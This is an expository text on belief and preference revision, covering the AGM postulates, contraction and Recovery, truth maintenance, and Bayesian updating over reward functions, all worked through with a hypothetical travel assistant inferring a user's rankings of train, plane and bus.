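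2. Take the best-ranked direct comparisons that are part of the cycle. Add them, with whatever follows by transitivity, unless this creates a contradiction. If it does, skip them all.
3. Do the same for the next level, and continue until no levels remain.

If the preference for train over plane ranks higher than the one for plane over bus, the operator adds it to the correction, bus over train. It then skips plane over bus, which would create a cycle, and returns the order bus, train, plane. If plane over bus ranks higher, the operator returns plane, bus, train. If the two tie, it keeps only bus over train.

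Ties cause the operator to discard more comparisons in longer rankings. If Ana reversed the first and last of ten options and all nine direct comparisons were tied, the operator would discard all nine and keep only her remark. With no ties, it would discard just one, but even that can change the ranking substantially, depending on which comparison it is. Discarding the comparison at either end of the list reverses nine of the 45 pairs, while discarding the middle one reverses 25.

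Haret and Wallner state four postulates for such operators. P1 requires the result to be a consistent ranking, possibly incomplete, built only from the new statement and old direct comparisons. It covers what Closure, Success, Inclusion and Consistency cover. It also rules out a picture in which Ana ranks the bus over both alternatives but has no view on train against plane, because "bus over plane" would then follow from neither the new statement nor the old direct comparisons. P2 corresponds to Vacuity and preserves every comparison outside the cycle. P3 and P4 correspond to Superexpansion and Subexpansion, and require the operator to choose consistently across revisions.

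Transitivity interferes with P3 and P4. Suppose the old ranking is train, plane, bus, ferry, and the assistant holds train over plane most firmly, then plane over bus, then bus over ferry. If Ana says she prefers the ferry to the train, the operator drops bus over ferry, its weakest comparison, and returns ferry, train, plane, bus. Now suppose she also says she prefers the bus to the train. The operator keeps train over plane but drops plane over bus, which would now create a cycle. Without plane over bus, the weaker bus over ferry no longer creates a cycle, so the operator keeps it and returns bus, ferry, train, plane.

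This violates P3, so Haret and Wallner apply P3 and P4 only to pairs of remarks that are "coordinated", meaning roughly that the second does not block any combination of old comparisons that the first allowed. They point out that ordinary belief revision needs no such restriction.

With the restriction in place, they prove a representation theorem, which states that an operator satisfies the four postulates exactly when some ranking of the direct comparisons generates it. Part of the proof recovers that ranking by giving the operator new information that, like Ana's remark, forces a choice between two comparisons, and then checking which one survives.

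Like Grove's theorem, this guarantees coherence but not accuracy. One of Haret and Wallner's example operators ranks comparisons by their position in the old list, with the top pair first. It satisfies the postulates, but after Ana's remark it would always produce the order bus, train, plane, whether she had taken the train three times or three hundred.

### Choosing the nearest ranking

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022), Haret and Wallner studied operators that revise a ranking to the nearest one compatible with new information. Their main measure is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Suppose the original ranking is train > plane > bus, and a correction puts bus above train. Three rankings fit the correction. Bus > train > plane and plane > bus > train are each at distance 2 from the original, and bus > plane >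 train is at distance 3, so the operator returns the first two. It satisfies close counterparts of the AGM postulates.

Haret and Wallner's language cannot express this result exactly, because a preference statement in it is a list of comparisons that all hold. The two nearest rankings agree only on bus over train, but a statement containing only that comparison also allows the ranking bus, plane, train, which the operator rejected. Haret and Wallner prove that this problem arises for every distance that meets four mild conditions, such as being the same in both directions and not depending on the names of the options. One distance that avoids the problem treats all different rankings as equally far apart, and it gives the rule that keeps only the new remark after a contradiction. They conjecture that no other distance-based operator avoids the problem for every number of options.

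An assistant could store both rankings and ask Ana about planes and buses. If it has to display a single list, Haret and Wallner offer a second kind of operator, which ranks the direct comparisons strictly and so always returns a complete ranking. Their example is a streaming service that believes a user likes arthouse films best, then biopics, then comedies, and learns that the user prefers comedies to arthouse films. If the service keeps the preference for arthouse films over biopics, they suggest, one may infer that this preference is more intense. That inference would be fair if the user had chosen what to keep, but the service chose, so the result shows which comparison the service ranked higher and isn't reliable evidence about the user.

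### When related preferences should change together

Each of the three possible rankings is the right one for some explanation of Ana's remark:

| Why Ana now prefers the bus to the train | Her new ranking | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Buses have become more comfortable | bus, train, plane | 2 |
| Trains have become unreliable | plane, bus, train | 2 |
| She needs to save money, and trains cost more than planes | bus, plane, train | 3 |

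If Ana changed her mind because the buses improved or the trains became unreliable, only that one option moves in her ranking. A need to save money affects all three options, so her preferences about planes should change along with her preference about trains. Minimal change gets this case wrong however the assistant breaks the tie, because neither of the two smallest revisions puts the plane in the middle, where Ana now ranks it. In her case, then, preferring the smallest revision means assuming that whatever changed her mind affected only one option.

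Grüne-Yanoff raises a similar objection with a diner who ranked an Afghan restaurant first, a Bangladeshi one second and a Chinese one third, and who now prefers Chinese to Afghan. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very alike, perhaps because both have a Pakistani chef, her change of mind may also be a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the complete reversal, which Hansson's rule rejects, best respects the coherence of her preferences. The example doesn't quite support this conclusion, because the ranking Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi also puts the Chinese restaurant above both others and reverses only two pairs. Similarity therefore gives a reason to choose between the two smallest revisions. To justify a complete reversal, the diner would also need a reason to reorder the two similar restaurants, as price reorders trains and planes for Ana.

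Grüne-Yanoff does not think the case refutes minimal change, because the principle protects a preference only while the person lacks an equally good or better reason to drop it, and here she has one. But he admits that the AGM-style model has difficulty representing such a reason. A modeller can mark preferences as the last to change, but cannot easily specify that if one preference changes, another must change too.

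Belief bases partly supply these conditional constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob expects Smith's vote because he assumes she will vote for the subsidy exactly if her party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. The assistant could likewise believe that Ana ranks planes over buses exactly if she ranks trains over buses. If it held this link firmly enough, her remark would move the bus above the plane as well. A second link, between "train over plane" and "train over bus", would produce the complete reversal.

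Neither Haret and Wallner's preference statements nor the language of Alechina and colleagues can express such a link, because they contain only comparisons and lists of comparisons. Hansson's language can, but Alechina and colleagues note that revision in it takes far more computation. More seriously, the links suit only one explanation. If Ana made her remark because trains had become unreliable, links based on saving money would wrongly put the plane below the bus.

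The links might work better as defaults that the assistant could withdraw when it learns more. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, combines minimal change with default reasoning about partly known preferences, though its abstract does not mention links of this kind.

Another reply is to revise the reasons and work out the comparisons from them. *Preference, priorities and belief* (2009) derives preferences between objects from a ranked list of properties, or priorities. Suppose Ana's priorities are comfort and then speed, that only the train is comfortable, and that the plane is faster than the bus. She then ranks the train first, the plane second and the bus last. If the bus costs €20, the plane €60 and the train €90, adding "under €30" and "under €70" to the top of her list reverses the ranking to bus, plane, train. A single change, a new concern with price, explains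 all three reversed comparisons. Her other priorities stay in place, which agrees with Gärdenfors's idea that beliefs with explanatory power should be the hardest to give up.

But storing reasons is not enough if the assistant only hears that Ana prefers the bus to the train. Adding only "under €30" to her priorities would account for the remark, and it produces the ranking bus, train, plane. This smallest change to her priorities is wrong in the same way as the smallest change to her ranking. The assistant needs a richer input, such as "I need to save money", to tell that price should also count when comparing trains and planes. Haret and Wallner's model, which does not represent where new preferences come from, cannot take such an input.

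AGM itself is more permissive than the methods designed for preferences. P1 forbids the ranking bus, plane, train because "plane over train" appears neither in the old ranking nor in the remark. The general postulates allow it, and a plausibility order could put it ahead of the other two rankings if people who make such remarks are usually trying to save money. But the assistant can't learn whether that is true of people from the postulates or the representation theorems.

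## Removing an inferred preference without replacing it

Ana's remark about buses gave the assistant a new preference to replace an old one. Other corrections only remove the reason for inferring a preference. For example, when the assistant learns that Ana's employer paid only for train tickets, it should stop believing that she prefers trains to planes, but it has no new reason to believe that she prefers planes. This kind of evidence is called an undercutting defeater. Contraction handles such cases because it gives up a sentence without replacing it.

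After the contraction, the assistant has no view on whether Ana prefers trains or planes, which is different from believing that she likes them equally. The preference language of Alechina and colleagues has separate statements for "prefers", "equally good" and "incomparable", and a set of preferences may contain none of the three for a given pair. If the assistant believes Ana is indifferent, it can book whichever is cheaper, but if it has no view, it should ask her.

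### From repealed laws to partial meet contraction

AGM began with contraction because Alchourrón and Makinson first studied how to remove norms from a legal code, which lawyers call derogation. Removing an explicit article is easy, but removing a norm that follows from several articles is not. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Normative Change* with a code stating that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and that the federal administration must be in the capital. A new law then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new law contradicts neither article by itself, only their joint consequence that the administration must be in Brasilia. To remove that consequence, lawyers have to drop one article or both, and the new law does not determine which.

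An assistant that has to give up "train over bus" is in the same position, because that statement follows from "train over plane" and "plane over bus". Partial meet contraction, the method of the 1985 AGM paper, handles such cases in three steps:

1. Find the remainders. A remainder is a subset of the old beliefs that does not imply the unwanted sentence and is as large as possible. With transitivity built into the logic, the assistant's two statements have two remainders, one containing only "train over plane" and the other only "plane over bus".
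2. Select the best remainders. A selection function, which the designer supplies, makes this choice.
3. Keep what the selected remainders have in common. If the function selects both, the assistant keeps neither statement.

Always selecting a single remainder preserves as many beliefs as possible, but in a belief set it leads to unwarranted conclusions. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana does not rank the bus over the train. Its belief set then also contains "either she does not rank the bus over the train, or she is left-handed" and "either she does not rank the bus over the train, or she is not left-handed". Together, these two sentences imply the belief being given up, so a remainder cannot contain both, and a remainder of maximal size contains one of them. Once the assistant accepts Ana's remark that she does rank the bus over the train, it must conclude that she is left-handed or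 that she is not, depending on which sentence it kept. Selecting every remainder removes too much, since after a contradiction the assistant would keep only the remark and its consequences. Partial meet contraction allows selections between these extremes.

Writing K ÷ A for the result of contracting K by A, the basic postulates are:

| Postulate | In symbols | What it requires when the assistant gives up "train over plane" |
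|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ A = Cn(K ÷ A) | The remaining picture contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | If A is not a logical truth, A ∉ K ÷ A | "Train over plane" goes. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ A ⊆ K | The assistant adds nothing. |
| Vacuity | If A ∉ K, then K ÷ A = K | If it never held the belief, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K ÷ A = K ÷ B | The wording makes no difference. |
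| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A | Adding "train over plane" again restores every belief that went with it. |

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies all six postulates exactly when some selection function generates it. Critics of Inclusion point out that people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, which they should also record. For instance, the assistant should drop the preference and add the employer's policy to its beliefs.

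The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, builds revision from contraction:

K * A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

To accept "bus over train", the assistant first gives up its belief that Ana does not rank the bus over the train, and then adds her remark to its remaining beliefs.

### A forged message and the Recovery postulate

Suppose a message that appears to come from Ana's sister says that Ana likes night trains. The assistant believes it, and so also believes that Ana likes some kind of train. It then discovers that the message was forged and contracts by the general claim. Later Ana's husband, a reliable source, mentions that she does like some kind of train. Let N stand for "Ana likes night trains" and G for "Ana likes some kind of train". Recovery then has the following effect:

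1. The forged message puts N into the belief set. G follows from N, and so does "if G, then N", because any conditional follows from its second half.
2. The assistant contracts by G. It must also drop N, since N implies G.
3. "If G, then N" stays. Suppose a remainder lacked it. Because a remainder is as large as possible, adding the conditional would have to bring G back, so the remainder would already imply "if (if G, then N), then G". In classical logic that sentence is equivalent to G, which a remainder cannot imply. Every remainder therefore contains the conditional, and so does whatever they have in common.
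4. The assistant adds G on the husband's word. G and the conditional together give N.

The assistant now believes again that Ana likes night trains, although its only source for this was the forgery. The same thing happens in terms of possible situations:

| Possibility | After the forged message | After contracting by G | After the husband's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana likes night trains | open | open | open |
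| She likes other trains, but not night trains | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| She likes no trains | ruled out | open | ruled out |

Contracting by G restores only possibilities in which G is false. The middle possibility, in which G is true, therefore stays ruled out, even though the forgery was the only evidence against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar historical example. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, gives up both beliefs on finding out that the book is a novel, and later hears from a good source that she had a child. Recovery then restores both the belief that she had a son and the belief that she had a daughter. More specific news can cause the same error. If the husband had said that Ana likes steam trains, G would follow, and the assistant would conclude that she likes night trains too.

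Revision by the Levi identity avoids this problem. When the assistant contracts by "not A" in order to add A, the leftover conditionals all begin "if not A", so they have no effect once A is in the belief set. Recovery matters when the assistant withdraws a belief without replacing it, as it should after an undercutting defeater.

Recovery does fit some ordinary cases. In an example from *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, someone expects to have enough money for the movies, realises that their wallet is at home, and then finds a twenty in their pocket. They again believe they have enough money, and it seems natural for their plans for the evening to return too.

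Recovery's defenders also have answers to the counterexamples. Makinson argued in 1997 that they depend on information about where beliefs came from, which a plain belief set does not contain. We know that N rested on the forgery, but the belief set contains N without its source. Glaister, in *Recovery recovered* (2000), argues instead that people who talk of giving up one belief often mean to give up more, and that the context shows how much more. On that view, the assistant should have dropped "if G, then N" along with G. Hansson, who had offered counterexamples himself, reviewed both defences in *Recovery and epistemic residue* (1999), before Glaister's was published. He concluded that Recovery is reasonable for belief sets as an idealisation, meaning a useful oversimplification.

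Glaister's point suggests a repair, which is to contract by N, the claim actually in the message. If the assistant considers "other trains only" and "no trains" equally plausible, this reopens both possibilities, and the husband's report then leaves night trains undecided. Recovery still holds and does no harm. But if the assistant considers "other trains only" more plausible, contracting by N reopens only that possibility. The assistant would then still believe that Ana likes some kind of train, with no evidence left for it. So the repair works only if the plausibility order reflects which beliefs the message supported, which is the information Makinson said was missing.

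Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, which drops Recovery but keeps belief sets. It retains only beliefs that are more entrenched than the one given up, so withdrawing one belief can remove an unrelated one. If the assistant believes that Ana likes trains and that she wants breakfast at her hotel, then either withdrawing the belief about trains removes the one about breakfast, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this property as highly implausible, and describes finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

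### Whether "train over bus" goes too

Once the employer's policy has discredited the train bookings, should the assistant also give up "train over bus", which it inferred partly from them?

With a belief base, the assistant loses "train over bus" automatically. The base lists only the two statements that came from bookings, and after the assistant deletes "train over plane", the remaining statement doesn't imply "train over bus". With a belief set, whether the assistant keeps "train over bus" depends on the plausibility order. Contraction keeps the assistant's current ranking as a possibility and adds the most plausible rankings that put the plane above the train. If the only ranking added is plane, train, bus, then the train is above the bus in both rankings, so the assistant keeps "train over bus". If the only ranking added is plane, bus, train, the assistant loses that belief.

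The belief base gives the better result here because the inferred preference had no other support. If Ana had said that she prefers trains to buses, the base would list her statement separately and the preference would survive. A base also handles the forged message, since it contains N but no separate conditional. Contracting by G therefore deletes N and leaves nothing that could restore N.

However, the result depends on how the designer divides the entries. Maranhão and colleagues call base contraction the safest method but note that it sometimes removes too much. If the assistant stored "Ana prefers trains to planes and window seats to aisle seats" as a single entry, withdrawing the train preference would also delete the seat preference.

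Alechina and colleagues' algorithm takes a set of preferences that includes the inferred ones and deletes as few statements as possible. Its running time grows linearly with the number of options. They prove that an operation makes the fewest possible deletions exactly when it satisfies versions of all the AGM postulates except Recovery, and another postulate that fixes the number of deletions. Recovery fails because their language has no conditionals. The algorithm deletes "plane over bus" along with "train over bus", and adding "train over bus" again does not restore "plane over bus".

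Minimality gives the wrong result for the employer's policy because counting deletions treats inferred and observed preferences alike. No option ranks between train and plane, so a minimal contraction by "train over plane" deletes only that statement and must keep "train over bus".

The assistant could remove "train over bus" separately, but then the order matters. Alechina and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Ana's ranking. If the algorithm contracts first by "train over bus", it also deletes "plane over bus", and contracting next by "train over plane" leaves nothing. Contracting in the other order deletes only the two unwanted statements and keeps "plane over bus", which three sound bookings support. Alechina and colleagues also give a fast method for removing several preferences together, but only for certain cases.

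### Recording the reasons for each conclusion

Truth maintenance systems decide what should fall by looking at the reasons for each belief. Jon Doyle's 1979 system stores every conclusion with one or more justifications. A justification lists the beliefs that must be present and, where needed, beliefs that must be absent. The system accepts a conclusion if at least one of its justifications holds and the chain of support does not run in a circle. For Ana, the record could look like this:

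| Conclusion | Must be present | Must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| train over plane | the three train bookings | "the employer dictated the bookings" |
| plane over bus | the three plane bookings | nothing |
| train over bus | train over plane; plane over bus | nothing |

When the assistant learns of the policy and accepts that the policy dictated the bookings, the justification for "train over plane" fails. "Train over bus" then loses its only justification, so the assistant withdraws both conclusions but keeps "plane over bus". If the assistant later finds that the policy began after the last booking, it can restore both conclusions without inferring them again, because it marked them as unsupported instead of deleting them.

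These systems came before AGM and lacked its general theory of rational change. However, Almeida and Casals note that AGM's operations are intractable in the worst case, and they argue that the early programs still offer useful lessons for building practical systems. In *Preference-based belief revision for rule-based agents*, Alechina, Jago and Logan (2008) define a contraction operation that satisfies the basic AGM postulates except Recovery, yet runs in polynomial time. It gives up the least preferred beliefs.

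Records of reasons do not always determine which preferences to remove. If the assistant has to give up "train over bus" itself, the record shows that it must also give up at least one of the two supporting preferences, but not which one.

### Discounting evidence in a Bayesian model

Contraction starts from a conclusion to be removed and deletes the sentence that states it. A Bayesian assistant has no such sentence to delete, so it can only do something analogous. The closest analogue is to start from the evidence that should no longer count, discount it, and recalculate every conclusion from the rest.

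Suppose the assistant considers two reward functions equally likely at first. One gives the train 3 and the plane 2, and the other reverses the numbers. With the Boltzmann model and β at 1, each train booking is about 2.7 times as probable under the first function as under the second. Three bookings multiply the odds by about 20, so the assistant becomes 95 per cent confident that Ana prefers trains. If it then learns that her employer would pay only for trains, the bookings no longer favour either function, because she would have made them under both, and the probability returns to 50 per cent. Learning that she prefers planes would instead push it towards zero.

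The assistant cannot make this correction from the figure of 95 per cent alone, because it does not show how much the bookings contributed. If the observations are independent once the reward function is fixed, and the assistant has a record of the bookings and the probabilities it assigned to them, it can divide out the factor that each booking contributed and rescale. If it also used the bookings to estimate β, it has to recompute the posterior from the remaining evidence. If it treated a message as certain, every possibility that conflicted with the message now has probability zero. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero, so the assistant would have to go back to an earlier distribution.

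The alternative is to allow for unreliable evidence from the start. Suppose the assistant begins with a 10 per cent probability that somebody else dictated Ana's choices. The three bookings then make it only 79 per cent confident that she prefers trains. Its confidence falls to 50 per cent if it learns that her employer did dictate them, and rises to 95 per cent if it learns that nobody did. The assistant never removes anything, because it treats the news about the employer as more evidence.

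Such a model can also handle the forged message. Suppose the assistant starts with a 20 per cent probability that Ana likes night trains, 40 per cent that she likes only other trains, and 40 per cent that she likes no trains. A forger who knows nothing about Ana would have written the same message in all three cases, so when the assistant discovers the forgery, it returns to those probabilities. The husband's report then rules out the possibility that she likes no trains, which raises the probability that she likes night trains to one third.

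All this depends on the designer having anticipated that the evidence might be unreliable. An assistant whose model cannot represent an employer's travel policy will keep treating the bookings as Ana's free choices, even after someone tells it about the policy.

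## Bayesian updating over reward functions compared with minimal change

When Ana says she would rather take a bus than a train, AGM requires the assistant to accept her statement and give up a belief that conflicts with it. Bayesian updating requires neither. The assistant calculates how likely she would be to say this under each hypothesis about her and, given her six earlier choices, may still believe that she prefers the train.

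### Ana's remark as one more observation

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses only six hypotheses, the strict rankings of train, plane and bus. Each ranking stands for all the reward functions that order the options that way, and each has a prior probability of one sixth. The likelihood comes from a simple model of noisy choice. Each time Ana chooses between two options or compares them aloud, she has an independent 10 per cent chance of going against her true ranking.

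The ranking train, plane, bus fits all six choices and conflicts with the remark, so the evidence has probability 0.9⁶ × 0.1 under it, or about 0.053. Doing the same for the other rankings and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the reward posterior:

| Ranking | After six choices | After the remark | If the remark is certainly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| train, plane, bus | 99.45% | 97.33% | 0 |
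| train, bus, plane | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0 |
| plane, train, bus | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0 |
| bus, train, plane | 0.14% | 1.20% | 49.97% |
| plane, bus, train | 0.14% | 1.20% | 49.97% |
| bus, plane, train | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.07% |

After the remark, the three rankings that put the train above the bus still have a combined probability of about 97.6 per cent. A second such statement lowers the figure to 82 per cent, and a third to 33 per cent. So Ana has to say it three times before the assistant's probability that she prefers the bus rises above 50 per cent.

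The last column looks much more like belief revision. The two rankings that reverse the fewest of Ana's old preferences share almost all the probability, and the complete reversal gets almost none. Friedman and Halpern's *Belief Revision: A Critique* describes Bayesian updating as giving observed events probability 1 and conditioning on them. Both of the last two columns do this, but in one the observed event is only that Ana spoke the words, and in the other it is that the words are true. Once the assistant is certain that the words are true, it cannot reverse the update if Ana later says "sorry, I meant the other way round".

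An answer of 97.6 per cent seems too high, considering that the assistant has never seen Ana choose between a bus and a train. Much of the confidence comes from the assumption that her mistakes are independent, not from Bayes' rule itself. If the planes were full all week, that one cause would explain all three train bookings. If the assistant therefore counts each set of three bookings as a single observation, one remark is enough to outweigh them, raising the probability that she prefers the bus from 16 to 63 per cent. Even with independent bookings, one remark would outweigh them if Ana misstated her preferences less than about once in 366 times.

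### Counting mistakes and measuring them

Under a fixed error rate, a mistake is equally likely however bad it is for the person, whereas the Boltzmann model makes worse mistakes less likely. This difference considerably changes the comparison with minimal change.

If the options in each ranking have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and β is about 2.2, Ana errs 10 per cent of the time when choosing between options one point apart, but only 1.2 per cent of the time when they are two points apart. If the assistant treats her remark as certainly true, the two smallest revisions now each have a probability of 36 per cent, and the complete reversal has 27 per cent, up from 0.07 per cent.

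The reason is that the models differ in what they have to explain. Under the ranking bus, train, plane, the three times Ana chose the plane over the bus were mistakes, and each lost her two points. Under bus, plane, train, all six of her choices were mistakes, but each lost her only one point. Those six smaller mistakes are nearly as likely as the three larger ones.

The contrast is sharper when the remark is treated as noisy evidence. After three statements, the fixed-rate model gives equal probability to the three rankings that each contradict three observations, while the Boltzmann model gives all six rankings a probability of exactly one sixth. After a fourth statement, the complete reversal becomes the most probable ranking in the Boltzmann model, at 33 per cent compared with 30 per cent for each of the smaller revisions.

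This matters in the case where Ana wants to save money, because the complete reversal is correct there and minimal change cannot find it. A Bayesian assistant may find it or dismiss it, depending on a detail of the choice model that its designer might have picked for convenience. The same detail affects the floating conclusion that the plane is not in the middle of her ranking. If the remark is treated as certain, that conclusion has a probability of 99.93 per cent under the fixed rate and 73 per cent under the Boltzmann model.

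### Hansson's model and Bradley's

Grüne-Yanoff compares Hansson's rule, which accepts the new preference and otherwise changes the ranking as little as possible, with a Bayesian model by the philosopher Richard Bradley. Bradley's model describes a person changing her own attitudes, which are represented by one probability function p and one desirability function v. It differs from a reward posterior, in which the assistant assigns a probability to each of many candidate reward functions.

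Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, builds on Richard Jeffrey's account of how beliefs change when evidence is uncertain, and treats changes in preference in a similar way. Suppose a person's desirabilities change for some set of mutually exclusive possibilities Aᵢ, while her beliefs stay the same. The new desirability of any other prospect X is then:

v*(X) = v(X) + Σᵢ (v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)) × p(Aᵢ | X)

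If Ana's liking for trains drops by two points, for instance, a mystery weekend with a 70 per cent chance of involving a train becomes 1.4 points less attractive to her. The rule is right only if her preferences conditional on each Aᵢ don't change.

But the formula is uninformative when the change is in the options themselves. If X is one of the Aᵢ, the formula reduces to the statement that the new desirability equals itself. Someone has to supply new numbers for the train, the plane and the bus, and any numbers that rank the bus above the train are acceptable.

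Grüne-Yanoff thinks minimal change, which he calls the principle of conservatism, should narrow this down. To apply it to Bradley's model, he needs a measure of how far two desirability functions differ, and he tries two. One counts the options whose desirability changes, and the other averages the changes in desirability after rescaling. He then tests the models on three cases.

**Three options in a row.** This is the restaurant case, which has the same form as Ana's. In her terms the results are:

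| New ranking | Pairs reversed (Hansson) | Options renumbered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plane, bus, train | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| bus, train, plane | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| bus, plane, train | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |

Grüne-Yanoff's own figures for Hansson's measure are 4, 4 and 6, because he counts both the removed comparison and its replacement. Counting renumbered options rules out the complete reversal, as Hansson's rule does, but averaging the changes allows it, which Grüne-Yanoff regards as a mistake.

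Treating the complete reversal as no bigger a change than the others is less clearly a mistake if the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Putting the bus, at 1, just above the train, at 3, takes about two points of movement in total, whether the bus rises, the train falls, or the two pass each other near the plane. The Boltzmann model gave the complete reversal significant weight for a similar reason.

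If a ferry is added as a fourth option at the bottom of Ana's list and she comes to prefer the bus to the train, twelve rankings are possible, and the three measures give different results. Moving the train to last place reverses three comparisons, but it is one of the smallest possible changes on one Bayesian measure because only one option's number changes. Swapping the train and the bus also reverses three comparisons, but it is one of the smallest changes on the other Bayesian measure. Hansson's rule selects the only two rankings that are closest to the original on all three measures. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting pairs is the most natural measure, since the effort of revising depends on how many comparative judgements a person has to alter.

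Two people both prefer A to B and B to C. One also explicitly prefers A to C, while the other has no view on that pair. Both then come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. If we drop the transitivity requirement from Hansson's model and forbid only cycles, the model gives a single result for the person with no view on A and C, who still prefers C to B. For the other person, there is a tie between keeping C over B and keeping A over C. Bradley's model represents both people by the same numbers, so it cannot treat them differently.

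### Testing the criticisms on a reward posterior

Grüne-Yanoff draws four criticisms of the Bayesian model from these cases. They are fairly strong against Bradley, although Grüne-Yanoff admits that setting aside changes of belief puts a model designed for richer information at a disadvantage. Some are stronger than others when applied to a reward posterior, which he does not discuss.

He calls Bradley's model unrealistic because it starts from new desirabilities for every option, whereas real changes often start with one comparison. A reward posterior can be updated on a single comparison, so Ana's remark was used unchanged.

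He also objects that Bradley's model doesn't explain how one reversal spreads to other preferences, since whoever supplies the new numbers has already decided that. The reward posterior answers this objection too, because Ana's remark about buses and trains also shifted the probabilities for planes. But it has no way to represent a change in Ana's own preferences. The calculation assumed that all seven observations reflected one fixed ranking, so her remark looks like a slip even if she had stopped liking trains the day before.

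The charge that the model ignores relevant information about similarity and incompleteness is partly right. A prior can encode similarity by making it likely that trains and planes rise or fall together, a kind of conditional link that Grüne-Yanoff concedes Hansson's model has trouble expressing. The posterior also reflects which pairs Ana has compared, because an unobserved pair contributes no evidence. But every reward function either ranks or ties any two options. Unless the designer adds hypotheses of another kind, a probability of 50 per cent can express that the assistant doesn't know whether Ana prefers the plane to the bus, but not that she has no ranking of the two, not even a tie.

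His remaining criticism is that adding a similarity measure to the Bayesian model may produce misleading advice. A reward posterior doesn't need such a measure, but the same problem arises in the choice model. The fixed error rate behaves like counting pairs, while the Boltzmann model behaves more like adding up points. A designer choosing between them faces much the same decision as Grüne-Yanoff, but data can help, because Ana's record will show if she rarely errs when the stakes are high.

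His case for counting pairs is also weaker when the reviser is a machine, because software doesn't share people's difficulty in giving up appetites and habits. Alechina and colleagues showed that minimal change becomes hard to compute once several preferences are involved. The Bayesian calculation can also become very large, since ten options have 3,628,800 strict rankings, but designers usually avoid this by describing options with a few features. Neither method is easier to compute in general.

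### When minimal change gives the Bayesian answer

According to *Preference revision and Bayesian updating*, whether the two methods agree depends on which attitudes the reasoner trusts while revising. The paper's theory derives an agent's probabilities from the agent's preferences between acts, including bets.

Suppose the assistant could bet on Ana's ranking. After the six choices, it much prefers a bet on "train over plane" to an equal bet on "plane over train". But on the supposition that Ana ranks the bus over the train, it is nearly indifferent between the two bets, because the complete table gives them probabilities of 49.97 and 50.03 per cent. When it then learns for certain that she does rank the bus over the train, it has to give up either its strong preference or its conditional near-indifference.

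Which revision is minimal depends on what the assistant trusts. If it trusts its conditional preferences, it makes the Bayesian revision and becomes nearly indifferent between the bets. If it trusts its unconditional preference for betting on "train over plane", it must now give the ranking bus, train, plane a probability of more than half and change its conditional attitudes.

For an observer interpreting someone's behaviour, the conditional preferences seem more trustworthy. The assistant was equally confident of "plane over bus" and "train over plane", on equally strong evidence, so protecting one of them would be arbitrary. There may be exceptions, because designers seldom think hard about what an assistant should believe supposing something very surprising is true, and a conditional attitude that nobody examined doesn't deserve much trust.

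Wang (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Preference Bayesianism*, develops a theory of the same kind, with the further motive that Bayes' rule requires new information to be an event that has occurred, and much real information is hard to express that way. Wang represents information by preference relations and obtains Bayes' rule as a special case of minimal change. Zhao, in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, also extends Bayesian ideas to qualitative input, namely statements that one event is at least as likely as another, and shows what follows from adding conservatism as an axiom. Coussement, de Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, treat an observation as a source of new indifferences between options and examine which AGM axioms their conditioning rule still satisfies. In the betting example, once the assistant is certain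 that Ana ranks the bus above the train, it has no reason to prefer one bet over another if both pay out only when she ranks the train higher.

The two methods differ further when a reasoner's probabilities are imprecise and are represented by a set of probability functions. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* shows that the usual Bayesian rule, which conditions every function in the set, can remove judgements that a minimal change could have preserved. This can cause dilation, in which learning something makes an estimate vaguer. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that Ana prefers the bus to the plane at 50 per cent, puts the chance that her sister does anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and treats their preferences as independent. It then learns that the two women agree. Conditioning every function in the set widens its estimate for Ana from exactly 50 per cent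 to the whole range from 0 to 100. If the assistant trusts its earlier estimate for Ana, it can make a minimal change that keeps the estimate and avoids dilation.

### Turning probabilities into beliefs

An assistant needs beliefs as well as probabilities when it tells Ana what it thinks her preferences are, or passes a short list of them to another program. If it only acted on probabilities, it could do without beliefs, and there would be nothing to compare with AGM. The obvious way to get beliefs from probabilities is to believe whatever has a probability above some threshold.

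This can violate AGM even in a small example. Suppose the assistant now accepts that Ana prefers the bus and is considering why. It gives a probability of 0.40 to buses having become more comfortable, 0.36 to trains having become unreliable, and 0.24 to her needing to save money. With a threshold of 0.75, it believes that either the buses became more comfortable or the trains became unreliable, since the probabilities of these two explanations add up to 0.76. It then learns that the trains are as reliable as ever.

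This news is compatible with what the assistant believes, so the AGM postulate Vacuity requires it to keep the belief and conclude that the buses improved. But the probability that they did is now 0.40/0.64, or 0.625, which is below the threshold. The assistant therefore loses its belief and has no opinion about the cause.

Losing it seems right, because nearly half the support for "the buses improved or the trains got worse" came from the explanation that has just been ruled out. An assistant that followed Vacuity would dismiss the possibility that Ana is short of money even though its probability is 37.5 per cent, and could put her on an expensive train when she would rather have flown.

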